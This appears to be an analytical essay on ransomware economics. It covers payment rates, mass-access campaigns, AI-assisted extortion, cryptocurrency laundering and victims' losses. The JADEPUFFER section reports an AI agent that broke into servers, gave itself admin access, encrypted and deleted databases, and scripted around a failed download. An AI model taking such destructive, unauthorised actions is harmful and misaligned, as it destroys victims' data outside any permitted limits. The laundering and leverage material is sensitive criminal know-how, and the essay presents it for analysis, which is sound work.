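The profit formula from the first section, p × R × (1 - f) - c, lets us compare how lower payment rates and cheaper hacking affect profit. The invented crew spends $20,000 per intrusion, half of it on technical work, and keeps $280,000 of each $400,000 ransom after laundering.

| Payment rate | Profit per intrusion | If technical work were free | If the whole intrusion were free |
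|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | $218,000 | $228,000 | $238,000 |
| 37% | $83,600 | $93,600 | $103,600 |
| 28% | $58,400 | $68,400 | $78,400 |
| 23% | $44,400 | $54,400 | $64,400 |
| 10% | $8,000 | $18,000 | $28,000 |
| 6.5% | -$1,800 | $8,200 | $18,200 |

Each percentage point of the payment rate is worth $2,800 per intrusion to this crew. The fall from 28% to 23% in Coveware's series would cost it $14,000 per intrusion, more than it could save if AI did all the technical work for free. The fall from 37% to 23% would cost it $39,200, almost twice what it spends on an intrusion. A fall of only about seven points would cancel out the savings even if the entire intrusion were free.

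At the bottom of the table, where the payment rate is 6.5%, the crew loses money and would presumably stop, but free technical work makes it profitable again. Cheap hacking could therefore keep an unsuccessful crew in business, even though it adds little to a successful crew's profits. *Ransomware Uses AI to Amp Up Negotiations* (Uren, 2026) reports that the groups INC and Lynx already use AI to hack more often because fewer victims pay.

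The table assumes a constant ransom, but real crews cannot keep it constant. At Coveware's median of $150,000 for the second quarter of 2026, the same crew would need 19% of its victims to pay to break even. But the victims who still pay may be those with the most to lose, so ransoms can grow as the payment rate falls.

### Cl0p's five campaigns

Cl0p's mass thefts come closest to testing what happens when a crew suddenly has access to hundreds of victims. Since 2021, according to Coveware, the group has repeated the same plan five times. It buys an exploit for a flaw unknown to the software's maker, in a product that many companies use to store or transfer files. It copies as much data as it can before anyone notices, then demands money from each affected organisation. It encrypts nothing, and it often never enters the victim's own network.

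| Product | Period | Organisations affected | Estimated share that paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accellion | early 2021 | more than 100 | about 25% |
| GoAnywhere | March 2023 | 100 to 150 | about 20% |
| MOVEit | mid-2023 | 2,000 to 3,000, directly or indirectly | about 2.5% |
| Cleo | 2024 | several hundred | none among Coveware's cases |
| Oracle E-Business Suite | late 2025 | hundreds | among the lowest of the five |

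The Accellion exploit reportedly sold for a few hundred thousand dollars. At $300,000, it would have cost at most $3,000 per victim. Coveware thinks Cl0p earned tens of millions. Companies had little experience of data-theft extortion in 2021. They often could not tell what the attackers had taken, and many saw payment as a practical way to end the problem. Cl0p had similar success with GoAnywhere two years later.

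Cl0p's MOVEit campaign had about 20 times as many victims as its GoAnywhere campaign. If Coveware's estimates are right, 50 to 75 MOVEit victims paid, compared with 20 to 30 GoAnywhere victims. On those figures, more access produced more paying victims, but their number grew far less than the total number of victims.

Part of the shortfall may be due to the difficulty of managing so many victims, which Lyne and MacColl mention in their RUSI essay. Someone has to answer each victim, find its files and decide how much to ask. The invented crew, which can negotiate with eight victims a month, would need 26 years to negotiate with all 2,500. Many MOVEit victims also had good reasons to refuse to pay. They could work out for themselves what Cl0p had taken, and some were affected only because a supplier used the software.

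The later campaigns suggest that victims' refusal to pay mattered more than Cl0p's capacity to negotiate with many victims at once. Cleo involved far fewer victims than MOVEit, yet none of Coveware's clients among them paid. That might be only because the stolen data was not very sensitive. In the Oracle campaign, though, the data was often sensitive and victims generally could not work out what had been taken. Similar conditions had worked very well for Cl0p in 2021, but this time it got one of its worst responses. Coveware concludes that companies had learned how little they gain by paying for silence. Few victims paid the other criminals who copied the plan, including those who stole data from customers of the data-storage company Snowflake in 2024.

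This is not a controlled experiment. Payment rates were falling for everyone between 2021 and 2025, and Coveware's estimates rest on its own cases. The campaigns also involved only data theft, and Akira, which encrypts its victims' systems, had different results with mass access.

#### Akira's SonicWall campaign

In 2024, Akira began stealing logins through a flaw in SonicWall's remote-access devices. Many of the logins still worked after customers had installed the fix, and the group used them for hundreds of intrusions. GuidePoint found 78 payments to Akira worth more than $42 million in the first half of 2025, and 39 worth $8.7 million in the first half of 2026, when the group had no comparable flaw to exploit. GuidePoint concludes that "access is the short-term determinant of ransomware payment volume".

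That conclusion conflicts with Lyne and MacColl's view that access does not limit ransomware. The number of payments halved, which supports GuidePoint, although experienced affiliates may also have left for other groups. Lost access does not as easily explain why the average payment also fell, by more than half. Still, Coveware found that Akira's high-volume attacks on mid-sized companies, which generally brought lower demands, had an above-average payment rate.

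The two cases suggest that plentiful access is most valuable to crews that can use it to stop victims from operating. Cl0p could steal from thousands of organisations at once, but the victims had little reason to pay. Akira had to break into and encrypt each network, but it got paid. AI that only finds more ways into networks would help with the first part of Akira's work, while AI that can also move through a network and destroy its backups would help with the part that makes victims pay.

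A new case may be a better test. In August 2026, someone used hundreds of AI agents to break into at least 440 servers running the print-management program PaperCut at 395 organisations. Arete says it is unclear whether the attacker plans to steal data, deploy ransomware or pass the access to others.

### Using AI to find leverage

Lyne and MacColl note that attackers often steal far more data than they can read, and that AI can search it for them. The best-documented example is FulcrumSec, which has been active since about September 2025 and does not encrypt victims' data.

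GuidePoint describes a negotiation over a complex database that FulcrumSec had stolen. The group explained in detail how a single identifier connected the names of the victim's customers to their bank accounts, identity documents and loan histories, and pointed out where the company had protected the data badly. GuidePoint did not see the group use a language model, but infers that it did, because the analysis was beyond the group's known abilities and the negotiation was too short for people to have analyzed the database by hand. FulcrumSec used the results to justify its price and had little reason to lower it.

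The group has been open about its methods in other attacks. Uren reports that it claimed to have taken 1.3 terabytes from Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the weight-loss drug Wegovy, and demanded $25 million. It told a journalist that a team of AI agents had analysed the company's private drug-discovery models. After attacking the electronics distributor Avnet, it said it had used Avnet's OpenAI key to pay for ChatGPT's summary of the stolen files.

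Other groups use or advertise similar tools. DragonForce tells victims it has lawyers on staff, and GuidePoint believes the "lawyer" is a language model. Samusenko (2026), in *ИИ-вымогатели* ("AI Extortionists"), reports that a group called TITAN claims to have a system that sorts up to 700 gigabytes of stolen files in under an hour, looks for signs of tax evasion and calculates the most the victim can pay.

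In the decision model, such tools raise the victim's estimate of L. Suppose the victim in the last row of the first table learns that the stolen files could do $1 million of avoidable damage, not $500,000. The highest ransom worth paying rises from $150,000 to $400,000. But AI gives the victim no proof that the criminals will delete the files. If the victim thinks there is a 20% chance that they will, the highest ransom worth paying is only $100,000, even with the larger loss. A precise list of stolen records may also determine whether the victim has to notify its customers, and once the customers know, the victim has less left to keep secret.

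No one has yet shown that these methods get more victims to pay. FulcrumSec accounted for 4% of Coveware's cases in the third quarter of 2026, when payment rates stayed near record lows. Ransomware.live's *Fulcrumsec* lists 30 victims, the latest from November 19, 2026, so the group evidently still finds the work worthwhile.

Inexperienced attackers with AI have done worse at this stage. Uren describes one person who broke into nine Mexican government agencies and another, in Ethiopia, who hacked at least 14 companies. Both used AI but struggled to turn their access into money. JADEPUFFER, the ransomware run by an AI agent, encrypted files without saving the keys, so it could not have restored them for a victim who paid. Its ransom note gave an example payment address copied from Bitcoin's documentation. A more capable model or a more careful user could easily avoid these mistakes, but building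 a record of keeping promises would take longer.

### Selling what victims won't buy

If around 80% of victims refuse to pay, most stolen data earns nothing. Leak Bazaar, a service advertised on a Russian-language forum in March 2026, offered to sell such data to other buyers. According to the advertisement, analysed in *Leak Bazaar* (Harper, 2026), the service would clean and sort stolen files with machine learning, have human analysts check the results, and sell the files by category, such as unpublished financial results for traders or research for competitors. The thief would keep 70% of the price. Buyers could pay full price for exclusive use or half price for data that remained on sale. The service asked for at least 100 gigabytes of mostly English-language files from companies with revenue above $10 million.

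Such a market would change the economics of a refusal. If V is what a crew earns by selling the files of a victim who doesn't pay, then

profit per intrusion = p × R × (1 - f) + (1 - p) × V - c.

If 20% of victims pay, the invented crew would need to earn $12,500 from each victim that refuses to gain $10,000 per intrusion, as much as it would gain from free technical work. If it keeps 70% of each sale, and ignoring the cost of laundering, it would have to sell each set of files for about $18,000.

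Buyers would also give the crew a reason to sell the files of victims who had paid. A better market for stolen data would therefore make a promise to delete it worth less to victims, and lost ransom income would offset part of the gain from sales.

MacColl and Lyne doubted that the idea would spread while ordinary extortion remained profitable. MacColl told The Record that studying individual datasets in depth doesn't fit a business that depends on large numbers of victims. Processing the files takes computing power and bandwidth, and a buyer has to trust a criminal's description of data that is hard to check before paying. Ransomware.live's *Leakbazaar* shows that the service listed nine victims on May 10, 2026, and none in the following six months. Its site was offline by late August.

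## Laundering and cashing out

A crew can't safely spend a ransom as soon as it arrives, because anyone who knows which address the victim paid can follow the coins on Bitcoin's public ledger. The ledger contains no names, but most exchanges, which trade cryptocurrency for ordinary money, have to check their customers' identities. Once the coins reach an exchange, police can ask who owns the account that received them, and the exchange can freeze that account. Police who obtain a wallet's private key can also take the coins directly.

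### Stages and prices

*The Dark Art of Financial Disguise in Web3* (2025), a survey of cryptocurrency laundering, divides the process into the three traditional stages. Placement brings criminal money into the financial system, layering hides its origin through many transfers, and integration returns it to the criminal as apparently legitimate wealth. Placement is easy for ransomware crews because the victim buys the cryptocurrency for them.

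One tool for layering is a mixer, which pools coins from many customers and pays each customer back in other customers' coins. *Economic Analysis of Ransomware* (Hernandez-Castro, Cartwright and Stepanova, 2017) reported that mixers charged around 2.5%. Customers also had to trust the operator not to keep their coins. According to the survey, exit scams were one reason users moved to Tornado Cash and similar programs, which mix coins without an operator holding them.

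Other services buy coins despite their criminal origin. Sellers sometimes accept 10% to 20% less than the market price, according to a 2026 Chainalysis study that Asia Times republished. The discount compensates buyers for the risk of being prosecuted or having the coins frozen.

| Step | Price | Speed | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving coins away from the ransom address | a small network fee | minutes to days | investigators follow the coins |
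| Mixing | about 2.5% in 2017 | varies | the operator steals the coins, or police seize the service |
| Selling coins of known criminal origin | sometimes 10% to 20% below market price | minutes at automated services | the buyer cheats, or police identify the seller |
| Cashing out through other people's accounts | a share of the money | irregular, because people do it by hand | a bank freezes the account, or its owner keeps the money |

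These prices leave out the risk of arrest, and that risk can last for years. Markovic (2026), in *Police dismantle crypto laundering service used by Conti and Rhysida*, reports that police shut down the service, SEVA, arrested four people and froze over €270 million, more than four years after Conti closed in 2022.

### The banks behind email spam

Researchers first measured cash-out as a bottleneck in a different crime, selling medicines, fake luxury goods and pirated software through spam. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) looked for the stage of this business where sellers had the fewest alternatives and switching would be most expensive.

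Researchers collected nearly a billion web addresses from three months of spam in 2010, visited the sites, and grouped them into 45 sales programmes by page design. Like ransomware-as-a-service operators, these programmes ran the business while affiliates brought in customers for a commission. The researchers then tried to buy from each major programme. Of 120 attempts, 76 received a card authorisation and 56 resulted in a completed payment. Their card issuer gave them the transaction records, which showed which bank had handled each sale for the merchant.

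The 76 authorised purchases went through only 13 banks, and three banks served the programmes behind more than 95% of the spam. That percentage is a share of advertising rather than sales, and it assumes that each programme used the same bank on all its sites, which the purchases largely confirmed.

The banks were a bottleneck because they were hard to replace as well as few in number. Domains were also concentrated, with almost 40% of those advertised registered through NauNet, but a spammer who lost a domain could buy another elsewhere for under a dollar. Hosting cost as little as $30 a month. A new merchant account, however, took days or weeks to obtain, and few banks knowingly accepted such business. Levchenko and colleagues kept buying for four more months, during which many programmes changed banks, but only one bank was new to the study.

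The paper measures the damage from losing a resource as

business impact = replacement cost + revenue lost during replacement.

Both terms were small for a domain and large for a bank account. The researchers proposed that American card issuers refuse payments to the banks that served spammers. A few test purchases could identify a new bank faster than a programme could open an account there.

### What pressure on card payments did

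Visa tightened its rules in 2011, and brand owners began making test purchases and reporting the sellers' accounts to the card networks. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) tracked the effects on 40 programmes over two years.

High-risk merchants paid 10% or more of their revenue for card processing, compared with under 2% for some ordinary shops. Their payment providers commonly held back another 10% of revenue for 90 to 180 days to cover refunds and fines. A programme with $1 million in monthly sales and a six-month holding period would have about $600,000 held back at any time, and could lose all of it if the bank closed the account.

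Nearly all accounts that drew a complaint disappeared within 30 days. McCoy and colleagues then checked what happened at their next purchase from the same programme, and compared this with what happened after accounts went out of use without a complaint.

| Next purchase | After no complaint (185 accounts) | After a complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
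| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| Failed, as did any later ones | 18% | 21% |

Complaints usually forced a programme to change banks. They were expensive for most programmes but hardly increased the share that stopped taking payments.

Sellers of pirated software did much worse. Purchases stopped working through six of the 16 software accounts that drew complaints, compared with eight of the 44 that drew none. These numbers are small, but other evidence suggests the same pattern. Savage (2013), who co-wrote both papers, reported in a talk that 90% of the software programmes had closed, new ones shut down quickly, and the affiliates still in business refused to sell Microsoft's products.

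Microsoft began its complaints in November 2011. A Latvian bank that several programmes used collapsed in the same month, so the complaints did not cause all of the initial disruption. But the collapse cannot explain why new accounts at other banks also failed. McCoy and colleagues argue that the campaign succeeded because it targeted every software programme and each replacement account, so even banks that specialised in risky customers had no reason to take the programmes on. The complaints against pharmacies were less complete, and the pharmacies were richer and more sophisticated. Fourteen pharmacy programmes also began phoning customers to check their orders, which made test purchases harder.

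Ransomware crews avoid this pressure when they collect payment, because they need no merchant account and victims cannot reverse a bitcoin transfer through a card company. The difficulty comes later, when the crews need somebody to turn the bitcoin into ordinary money.

### How ransomware crews move their money

*A Tale of Two Markets* (Oosthoek, Cable and Smaragdakis, 2022) compares 16 ransomware-as-a-service groups with 71 simpler operations, which spread malware widely and charged fixed ransoms. Its data cover 13,497 payments worth $101 million, of which the simpler operations received $5.5 million.

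Ransomware-as-a-service groups typically emptied an address within minutes or hours of a payment, often in a single transfer. They mainly sent the money to mixers and exchanges under US sanctions. Less sophisticated groups took longer, made many small transfers and showed no clear laundering strategy. They often used exchanges that keep customer records, so Oosthoek and colleagues expect police to have a better chance of recovering these payments, but the sums are usually too small to justify the effort.

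The difference in speed is less certain than it looks. The researchers measured the time from the first payment into an address to the last transfer out. Simpler crews reused addresses, sometimes for hundreds of victims, so their times would be longer even if they moved each ransom immediately. One early group, Locky, supplied 7,037 of the 7,160 ransomware-as-a-service addresses. Unlike most crews, Locky had a developer who owned an exchange, according to French court documents.

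The study also looked only at the first place the money went. Moving coins quickly out of the ransom address makes them harder to intercept, but it doesn't turn them into cash. Later data suggest that even organised groups don't use mixers consistently. Cable and colleagues found that mixers were the most common illicit destination in their larger set of payments, but only 42% of the ransom addresses sent money to one.

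Castaño and colleagues used LockBit's leaked database to trace where ransoms went after they were paid into 19 addresses. In 16 cases, 19% to 20% of the money went to an address that LockBit's operators controlled, matching their advertised share. Those addresses mostly sent no money on, so the operators had apparently not yet tried to spend their cut.

The affiliates' money moved further. About 26% of the total went straight to three exchanges. In seven cases, the money later reached one of two collecting addresses. Each belonged to a known exchange and had received more than 200,000 bitcoin in total, of which LockBit's payments were a tiny part. The exchanges may know the account holders' names, but a holder may have rented the account to someone else. The data cover too few payments to show how most affiliates cash out, but they do show that some still depended on large exchanges in 2025.

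### Chinese-language laundering networks

A Chainalysis study republished by Asia Times estimates that criminals laundered more than $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, up from $10 billion in 2020. Chinese-language networks handled $16.1 billion of the 2025 total. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) reports that these networks grew from a handful of active wallets to nearly 1,800 in a few years.

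Estimates of the size of the Chinese laundering networks vary greatly. The Senate Banking Committee's *National security advisory open source reporting on risks posed by digital assets* cites a TRM Labs figure of over $100 billion for these networks alone, which is more than Chainalysis's total for all laundering. The two companies must be counting different things, so the growth in Chainalysis's figures over time is more informative than either total, though some of that growth may come from Chainalysis getting better at identifying laundering.

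Chainalysis divides the networks' services into six types:

- brokers who recruit people to rent out their bank or exchange accounts
- teams of money mules, who pass money through many accounts
- informal traders who exchange currencies without identity checks
- dealers in discounted coins of criminal origin
- gambling services
- services that mix or swap cryptocurrencies

The dealers in discounted coins are the fastest. They cleared very large transfers in an average of 1.6 minutes in late 2025, and took 236 days to handle their first billion dollars. The mule teams took 1,277 days to reach the same total. Their members have to make transfers by hand from their own accounts, and one vendor warned that same-day requests depended on who was available.

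Tom Keatinge of the Royal United Services Institute told Chainalysis that China's limits on taking money abroad explain the networks' rapid growth. Wealthy people want to move money out of the country, criminals in the West have money to clean, and a broker can match the two. If he is right, the supply of laundering services depends partly on people who have nothing to do with hacking, and arresting ransomware crews will do little to reduce it.

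The networks also advertise on "guarantee platforms", marketplaces that hold a customer's payment in escrow and publish reviews of vendors. These platforms partly replace personal trust, so someone with stolen coins may not need to know a launderer personally. However, a good review is weak protection for someone moving millions of dollars.

### Action against exchanges, mixers and marketplaces

Governments have acted against most kinds of laundering service. In March 2025, American, German and Finnish authorities took down Garantex, a Russian exchange that ransomware groups had used. In August, the US Treasury sanctioned Grinex, an exchange that it said Garantex's employees had created as a replacement. In June 2026, the FBI, Europol and others seized the domain of AudiA6, a laundering service for ransomware payments, and arrested suspects, according to *Ransomware Crypto Laundering Platform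 Taken Out by FBI and Europol* (Palmer, 2026). The action against SEVA followed in December.

The United States sanctioned the mixers Blender.io, Tornado Cash and Sinbad in 2022 and 2023. *zkMixer* (2025) reports that illicit flows through mixers fell from $1.01 billion in 2022 to $504 million in 2023, but *Topological Analysis of Mixer Activities in the Bitcoin Network* (2025) notes that demand for mixers continued. An American appeals court later overturned the sanctions on Tornado Cash, ruling that its unchangeable code is nobody's property, and the Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list.

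Checks on money leaving mixers have gaps too. *How Attackers Launder Funds through Mixers* (2026) examined 27 real laundering cases on Ethereum, the network behind the second-largest cryptocurrency, and found that existing screening and tracing methods gave only limited coverage.

The guarantee platforms have been hard to suppress because the vendors who advertise on them do the laundering. Telegram removed accounts belonging to the largest, Huione, and the US Treasury moved to cut its parent company off from American banks. Chainalysis found that vendors continued on other platforms, where many had already been advertising.

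Having to move to another laundering service hurts criminals, as having to move hurt the spam programmes. When police raid a service, customers can lose the coins they have in it, and its records may identify other customers. The €270 million frozen in the SEVA case is large compared with the roughly $820 million that ransomware crews received in 2025, though some of the frozen money may have come from other crimes.

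### The Bybit theft

On February 21, 2025, hackers stole about $1.5 billion in ether, Ethereum's currency, from the exchange Bybit. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea, whose government uses stolen cryptocurrency as income. No ransomware crew has had to launder nearly this much at once. Investigators were tracing the coins within hours.

The thieves converted most of the ether into bitcoin within two weeks. In April, Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, reported that about 69% of the money was still traceable, 28% had "gone dark" and just under 4% was frozen. Two months of public pursuit had frozen less than $60 million. At the end of April, German police took down eXch, an exchange suspected of handling some of the proceeds, and seized €34 million, but the exchange had already processed the transfers.

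These figures show that the thieves could move the coins but don't establish that they could spend them. Traceable bitcoin can still be seized if it reaches an exchange that cooperates with police. Converting large sums to ordinary money takes longer, and North Korean hackers often use Chinese-language services to do it. Chainalysis estimated that they usually take around 45 days to launder the proceeds of a major theft.

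North Korea is also an unusual customer for launderers. Unlike an independent thief, who has to worry about both the money and prison, it can wait to cash out, and its own staff face little risk of arrest at home.

Freezing may work better in some cases. Basis Desk's *DOJ Interdicts $2.7B in North Korea and Cartel Crypto Schemes* (2026), an AI-generated news article, reports that the US government restrained over $1.2 billion of $6 billion stolen from Binance. If so, the thieves lost access to a fifth of the money, about five times the share frozen after the Bybit theft.

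### A cap or a tax

Laundering acts as a tax on theft if it takes a share of each additional dollar, and as a cap if the thief can't turn money stolen beyond a certain amount into anything usable.

The invented crew from the first section has a launderer who can handle only five victims a month, each worth $50,000 in profit. Suppose the crew can also sell coins on an open market, where it loses 40% of their value instead of 30%. Each additional victim then brings in $60,000 after laundering and $40,000 in profit. The crew would attack eight victims a month, the most it can negotiate with, and its monthly profit would rise from $250,000 to $370,000. Laundering would then reduce the profit from each additional victim instead of limiting the number of victims, and negotiation would become the throughput bottleneck.

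Laundering costs can still stop attacks if they exceed the crew's break-even point, which is a share 1 - c/(p × R) of each ransom, where c is the $20,000 cost of an intrusion, p is the payment rate and R is the $400,000 ransom.

| Payment rate | Average ransom income per intrusion | Laundering loss that removes all profit |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | $100,000 | 80% |
| 15% | $60,000 | 67% |
| 10% | $40,000 | 50% |
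| 6.5% | $26,000 | 23% |

Pressure on laundering should first drive out the crews that rarely get paid. They could not survive losses far above the 10% to 20% discount that Chainalysis reports, whereas a successful crew could.

Most of the market evidence suggests that laundering takes a share of criminals' proceeds rather than limiting how much they can launder. Ransomware payments are only about 1% of the $82 billion that Chainalysis says criminals laundered in 2025, so doubling them would add little to the total. Laundering vendors survived the loss of their largest marketplace, and the Bybit thieves quickly moved more money than all ransomware victims pay in a year.

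The best evidence for a cap comes from individual thieves. Ilya Lichtenstein stole about 120,000 bitcoin from the exchange Bitfinex in 2016. When the US Justice Department seized what it could find in early 2022, about 94,000 were still in his wallet. He and his wife had moved only about a fifth of the coins in more than five years, and both went to prison. He had stolen far more than he could safely spend. Today's Chinese-language networks might have helped him launder more, but they were much smaller then.

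The campaign against pirated software shows that enforcement can cap how much criminals take in, rather than only reduce their profits, when it covers every seller and every replacement account. Two card networks could impose such enforcement on banks all over the world. Cryptocurrency has no equivalent authority, and some of the exchanges and brokers operate where Western police have little influence. Laundering therefore probably only reduces profits for established crews with good contacts, but comes closer to capping how much newcomers and individuals with very large sums can cash out.

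### What AI could change

Software already does much of the technical work of laundering. Hernandez-Castro and colleagues concluded from the timing and number of transfers that the criminals behind Cryptolocker, ransomware that appeared in 2013, had completely automated how they moved their ransoms. AI can make laundering software easier to write and adapt, but a group that can already move cryptocurrency in minutes gains little from moving it faster.

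AI could do more for the manual services. It can write recruitment advertisements in many languages, answer customers, keep track of hundreds of accounts and help forge identity documents. Cheaper forgeries might increase the supply of accounts, at least until exchanges improved their checks. Exchanges and investigators can also use AI to spot suspicious accounts and follow coins through more transfers than a person could.

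An AI model would not supply the scarce inputs. Brokers pay people to lend their names and bank accounts, and warn recruits in advertisements that they will bear the legal consequences. A model cannot take that risk for the recruits. It also can't give a newcomer a record of honest dealing, make a launderer return the money, or remove a transfer from the public ledger.

Improvements in laundering could nevertheless be worth as much to a crew as better hacking. The total loss combines the fee with the chance of a freeze:

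share lost = 1 - (1 - fee) × (1 - chance of losing the coins).

With a 15% fee and a 4% chance of a freeze, the expected loss is about 18%. If the invented crew lost that much instead of 30%, its profit per intrusion would rise by about $11,600, slightly more than the $10,000 it would gain if AI did all of its technical work for free.

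## Why a limit on profit need not limit harm

The invented crew from the first section loses money if fewer than about 7% of its victims pay. But a victim that refuses to pay still has to rebuild its systems, do without them in the meantime and live with the theft of its files. Payment and laundering limit what criminals earn, which may be a poor guide to what their victims lose. For N intrusions,

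criminals' income = N × p × R

victims' losses = N × D

where p is the payment rate, R the ransom and D the average damage from an intrusion, leaving out any ransom. A lower payment rate cuts income at once. It cuts losses only if it leads criminals to attack less often.

### Losses without a ransom

In late August 2025, an attack forced the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) to shut down its computer systems and stop production around the world. The Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025), which rates the severity of British cyber incidents, estimated the cost to the United Kingdom at £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion), with a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion. The attack affected more than 5,000 organisations, and most of the cost was lost output at JLR and its suppliers. The estimate leaves out any ransom (ITPro, *Former NCSC head says the Jaguar Land Rover attack*). The centre published this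 modelled estimate before production had fully recovered, so it depends on assumptions about the speed of the recovery. But even the low end of the range is more than twice what all ransomware crews are known to have received that year.

The attackers may never have asked JLR for money. Samusenko summarises a New York Times investigation from June 2026, which found that the attackers told the company not to contact the authorities and promised to get in touch within 72 hours. JLR called the police anyway, and no demand followed. A loose collective of cybercriminals first claimed the attack, according to The Star's *A US$2.5bil whodunit* (2026), but investigators now blame Russian hackers. Investigators have not established whether the Kremlin ordered or tolerated the attack.

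Muncaster (2026) reports in *Russian Hackers Accused of Destructive Attack on Jaguar Land Rover* that experts see signs of state backing in the novel ransomware, the timing and the efforts to hide who was responsible. The hackers had been in the network for months and struck just before a major launch of new models. The timing is weak evidence of sabotage, because an extortionist would also want to strike when a stoppage costs the most.

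Ordinary ransomware attacks also cost victims a lot whether or not they pay. In Sophos' 2026 survey, the median ransom payment fell from $1 million to $769,000 in a year, while the average recovery cost rose 11% to $1.7 million, even though more victims could restore their data without the criminals' key. Of the organisations with encrypted data, 66% restored it from backups, up 12 percentage points.

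The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* reports Chainalysis figures for the whole market, in which claimed attacks rose by 50% while payments fell slightly. If Sophos' average applied to all of these attacks, total recovery costs would have risen by about two thirds (1.5 × 1.11 = 1.67). That is probably too high, because criminals' claims are unreliable and many of the additional victims may have been small. But if the claims are roughly right, total losses rose unless the average attack became at least a third less damaging.

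The effect of refusing to pay a ransom also depends on the reason for refusing. A company with good backups loses less by refusing, but one that refuses because sanctions forbid the payment may lose more than if it had paid. In the earlier example, paying was worth up to $1.7 million to the victim without backups, so a ban on paying the $400,000 ransom would leave it $1.3 million worse off and cost the crew $280,000. The ban would reduce harm overall only if it deterred enough attacks.

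### The JADEPUFFER attack

A ransomware attack in 2026 succeeded as an intrusion but failed completely as extortion. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026), written for the cloud-security company Sysdig, describes it as the first documented case of ransomware run from start to finish by a large language model. The title is Sysdig's name for the operator.

The AI agent got in through a server running Langflow, an open-source tool for building applications on language models. A known flaw let anyone who could reach the server run code on it without logging in. The server was probably a decoy for observing attackers, since Clark mentions text planted there for the agent to find. The agent searched it for passwords, cloud keys and cryptocurrency wallets, copied its database and explored the network around it. It also scheduled a task that contacted the attacker's server every 30 minutes.

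The agent's real target was a separate production server with a MySQL database and Nacos, a program that stores settings for other programs. The agent logged in to the database with administrator credentials, though Sysdig does not know where they came from. It then attacked Nacos, partly through a flaw known since 2021, and gave itself an administrator account. When its first login with that account failed, it worked out the cause and sent a correct fix 31 seconds later.

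The agent encrypted all 1,342 configuration records in Nacos, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. Then it deleted whole databases. In a code comment, it described the databases as "High-ROI" (high return on investment) and wrote that another server held a copy of the data, but Sysdig found no evidence of a copy.

The victim could not have recovered the records by paying, because the agent had generated a random key, displayed it once, and neither saved it nor sent it anywhere. The payment address was also the standard example in Bitcoin's developer documentation, which a model could easily reproduce from its training data. Clark leaves open whether this was a mistake, because the address also belongs to a working wallet. It has received about 46 bitcoin over the years, and somebody has moved every deposit out. The operator may control that wallet, but if the model made up the address,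 a ransom would have gone to a stranger.

The operator soon corrected the problem with the key. Clark (2026) reports in *JADEPUFFER evolves* that the same operator returned to the Langflow server in July with purpose-built ransomware called ENCFORGE, which locks the encryption key with a public key so that whoever holds the matching private key can restore the files. The ransom note gave the same email address as before. When the agent could not download ENCFORGE to the server, it wrote and revised workaround scripts, and had a complete version in under five and a half minutes.

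ENCFORGE encrypts about 180 file types, including AI models and their training data. Sysdig estimates that rebuilding one commercial model costs between $75,000 and $500,000. The program cannot copy files out, so the threat is destruction rather than disclosure, as Mascellino (2026) points out in *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models*. A victim with good backups would have little reason to pay.

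An incompetent extortionist can do more lasting damage than a competent one. Better ransomware makes the operator more likely to get paid, but it could also make the attack less harmful to a victim who pays, because the decryption key might work.

### How autonomous the agent was

Sysdig bases its case for autonomy mainly on how the agent behaved once inside. It sent more than 600 distinct commands in a short time, explained its reasons in comments that people rarely write, and diagnosed its own errors within seconds. It also acted on the planted text in a way that made sense only if it had understood the text.

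Other researchers dispute the claim that no human was in charge. Scholes (2026), in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, quotes Aaron Walton of the security company Expel, who says that a person directed the model and that many reports overlooked this. Walton thinks the operator was unskilled because they let the model encrypt a system without making sure it stored the key. Lyne and MacColl of RUSI go further, writing that a human oversaw the attack at every stage.

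Walton and Sysdig disagree less than this suggests. Clark's second report also describes a human pointing an agent at a target, and the unexplained administrator credentials would fit an operator who had prepared the attack. The evidence fits constant oversight less well, because a person had little time to review a 31-second repair, and anyone watching closely who wanted a ransom would presumably have kept the key.

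An amateur with a capable agent can do serious harm. This operator apparently didn't know how to run an extortion but could still destroy a company's data. The threat-intelligence company ZeroFox argues that a shortage of people able to link the steps of an attack has very likely been the main limit on the supply of ransomware for years, and that an agent can now fill the gap. LockBit's records give this some support, because 75 of its 194 affiliates never reached a negotiation. If agents had got those 75 into more networks, they would have damaged more companies even if nobody had paid.

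### Whether unprofitable attackers quit

The natural objection is that unprofitable crime should shrink. An attacker who spends months encrypting companies' data without receiving a ransom will eventually run out of money or patience, and others will hear that the attacks are unprofitable. If criminals follow profit, as Lyne and MacColl think, the payment rate still determines the number of attacks, after a delay.

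They also expect few criminals to adopt AI agents unless existing methods become much less profitable. This decline in profitability may already be happening, since the 2025 figures imply that income per claimed attack fell by about a third.

How much harm occurs during the delay depends on how fast unpaid attackers quit and how many new ones arrive. Suppose E new attackers start each month, none of them ever gets paid, and a fraction x of those active quits each month. Their number settles at

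active attackers = E/x.

If 100 people start each month and a third of those active quit each month, 300 are active at any time. If AI doubles the number of newcomers, 600 are active, and two thirds would have to quit each month to bring the number back to 300. The harm can therefore continue as long as new people keep trying, even if each of them soon quits.

There is little evidence on either number. The high failure rate among LockBit's affiliates evidently did not deter applicants, and Herley's argument about rare successes suggests that unpaid attackers may also be slow to leave. JADEPUFFER's operator got better tools after a botched extortion. AI could also make the work less tedious, which would remove one reason for quitting.

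The reply is even weaker when intrusions are cheap, because an attacker who spends almost nothing on each one can afford to fail almost every time. The table uses the invented crew, which keeps $280,000 of each ransom after laundering, and assumes every intrusion does $500,000 of damage.

| Cost per intrusion | Payment rate needed to break even | Intrusions per paying victim | Damage per paying victim |
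|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 7.1% | 14 | $7 million |
| $10,000 | 3.6% | 28 | $14 million |
| $1,000 | 0.36% | 280 | $140 million |
| $100 | 0.036% | 2,800 | $1.4 billion |

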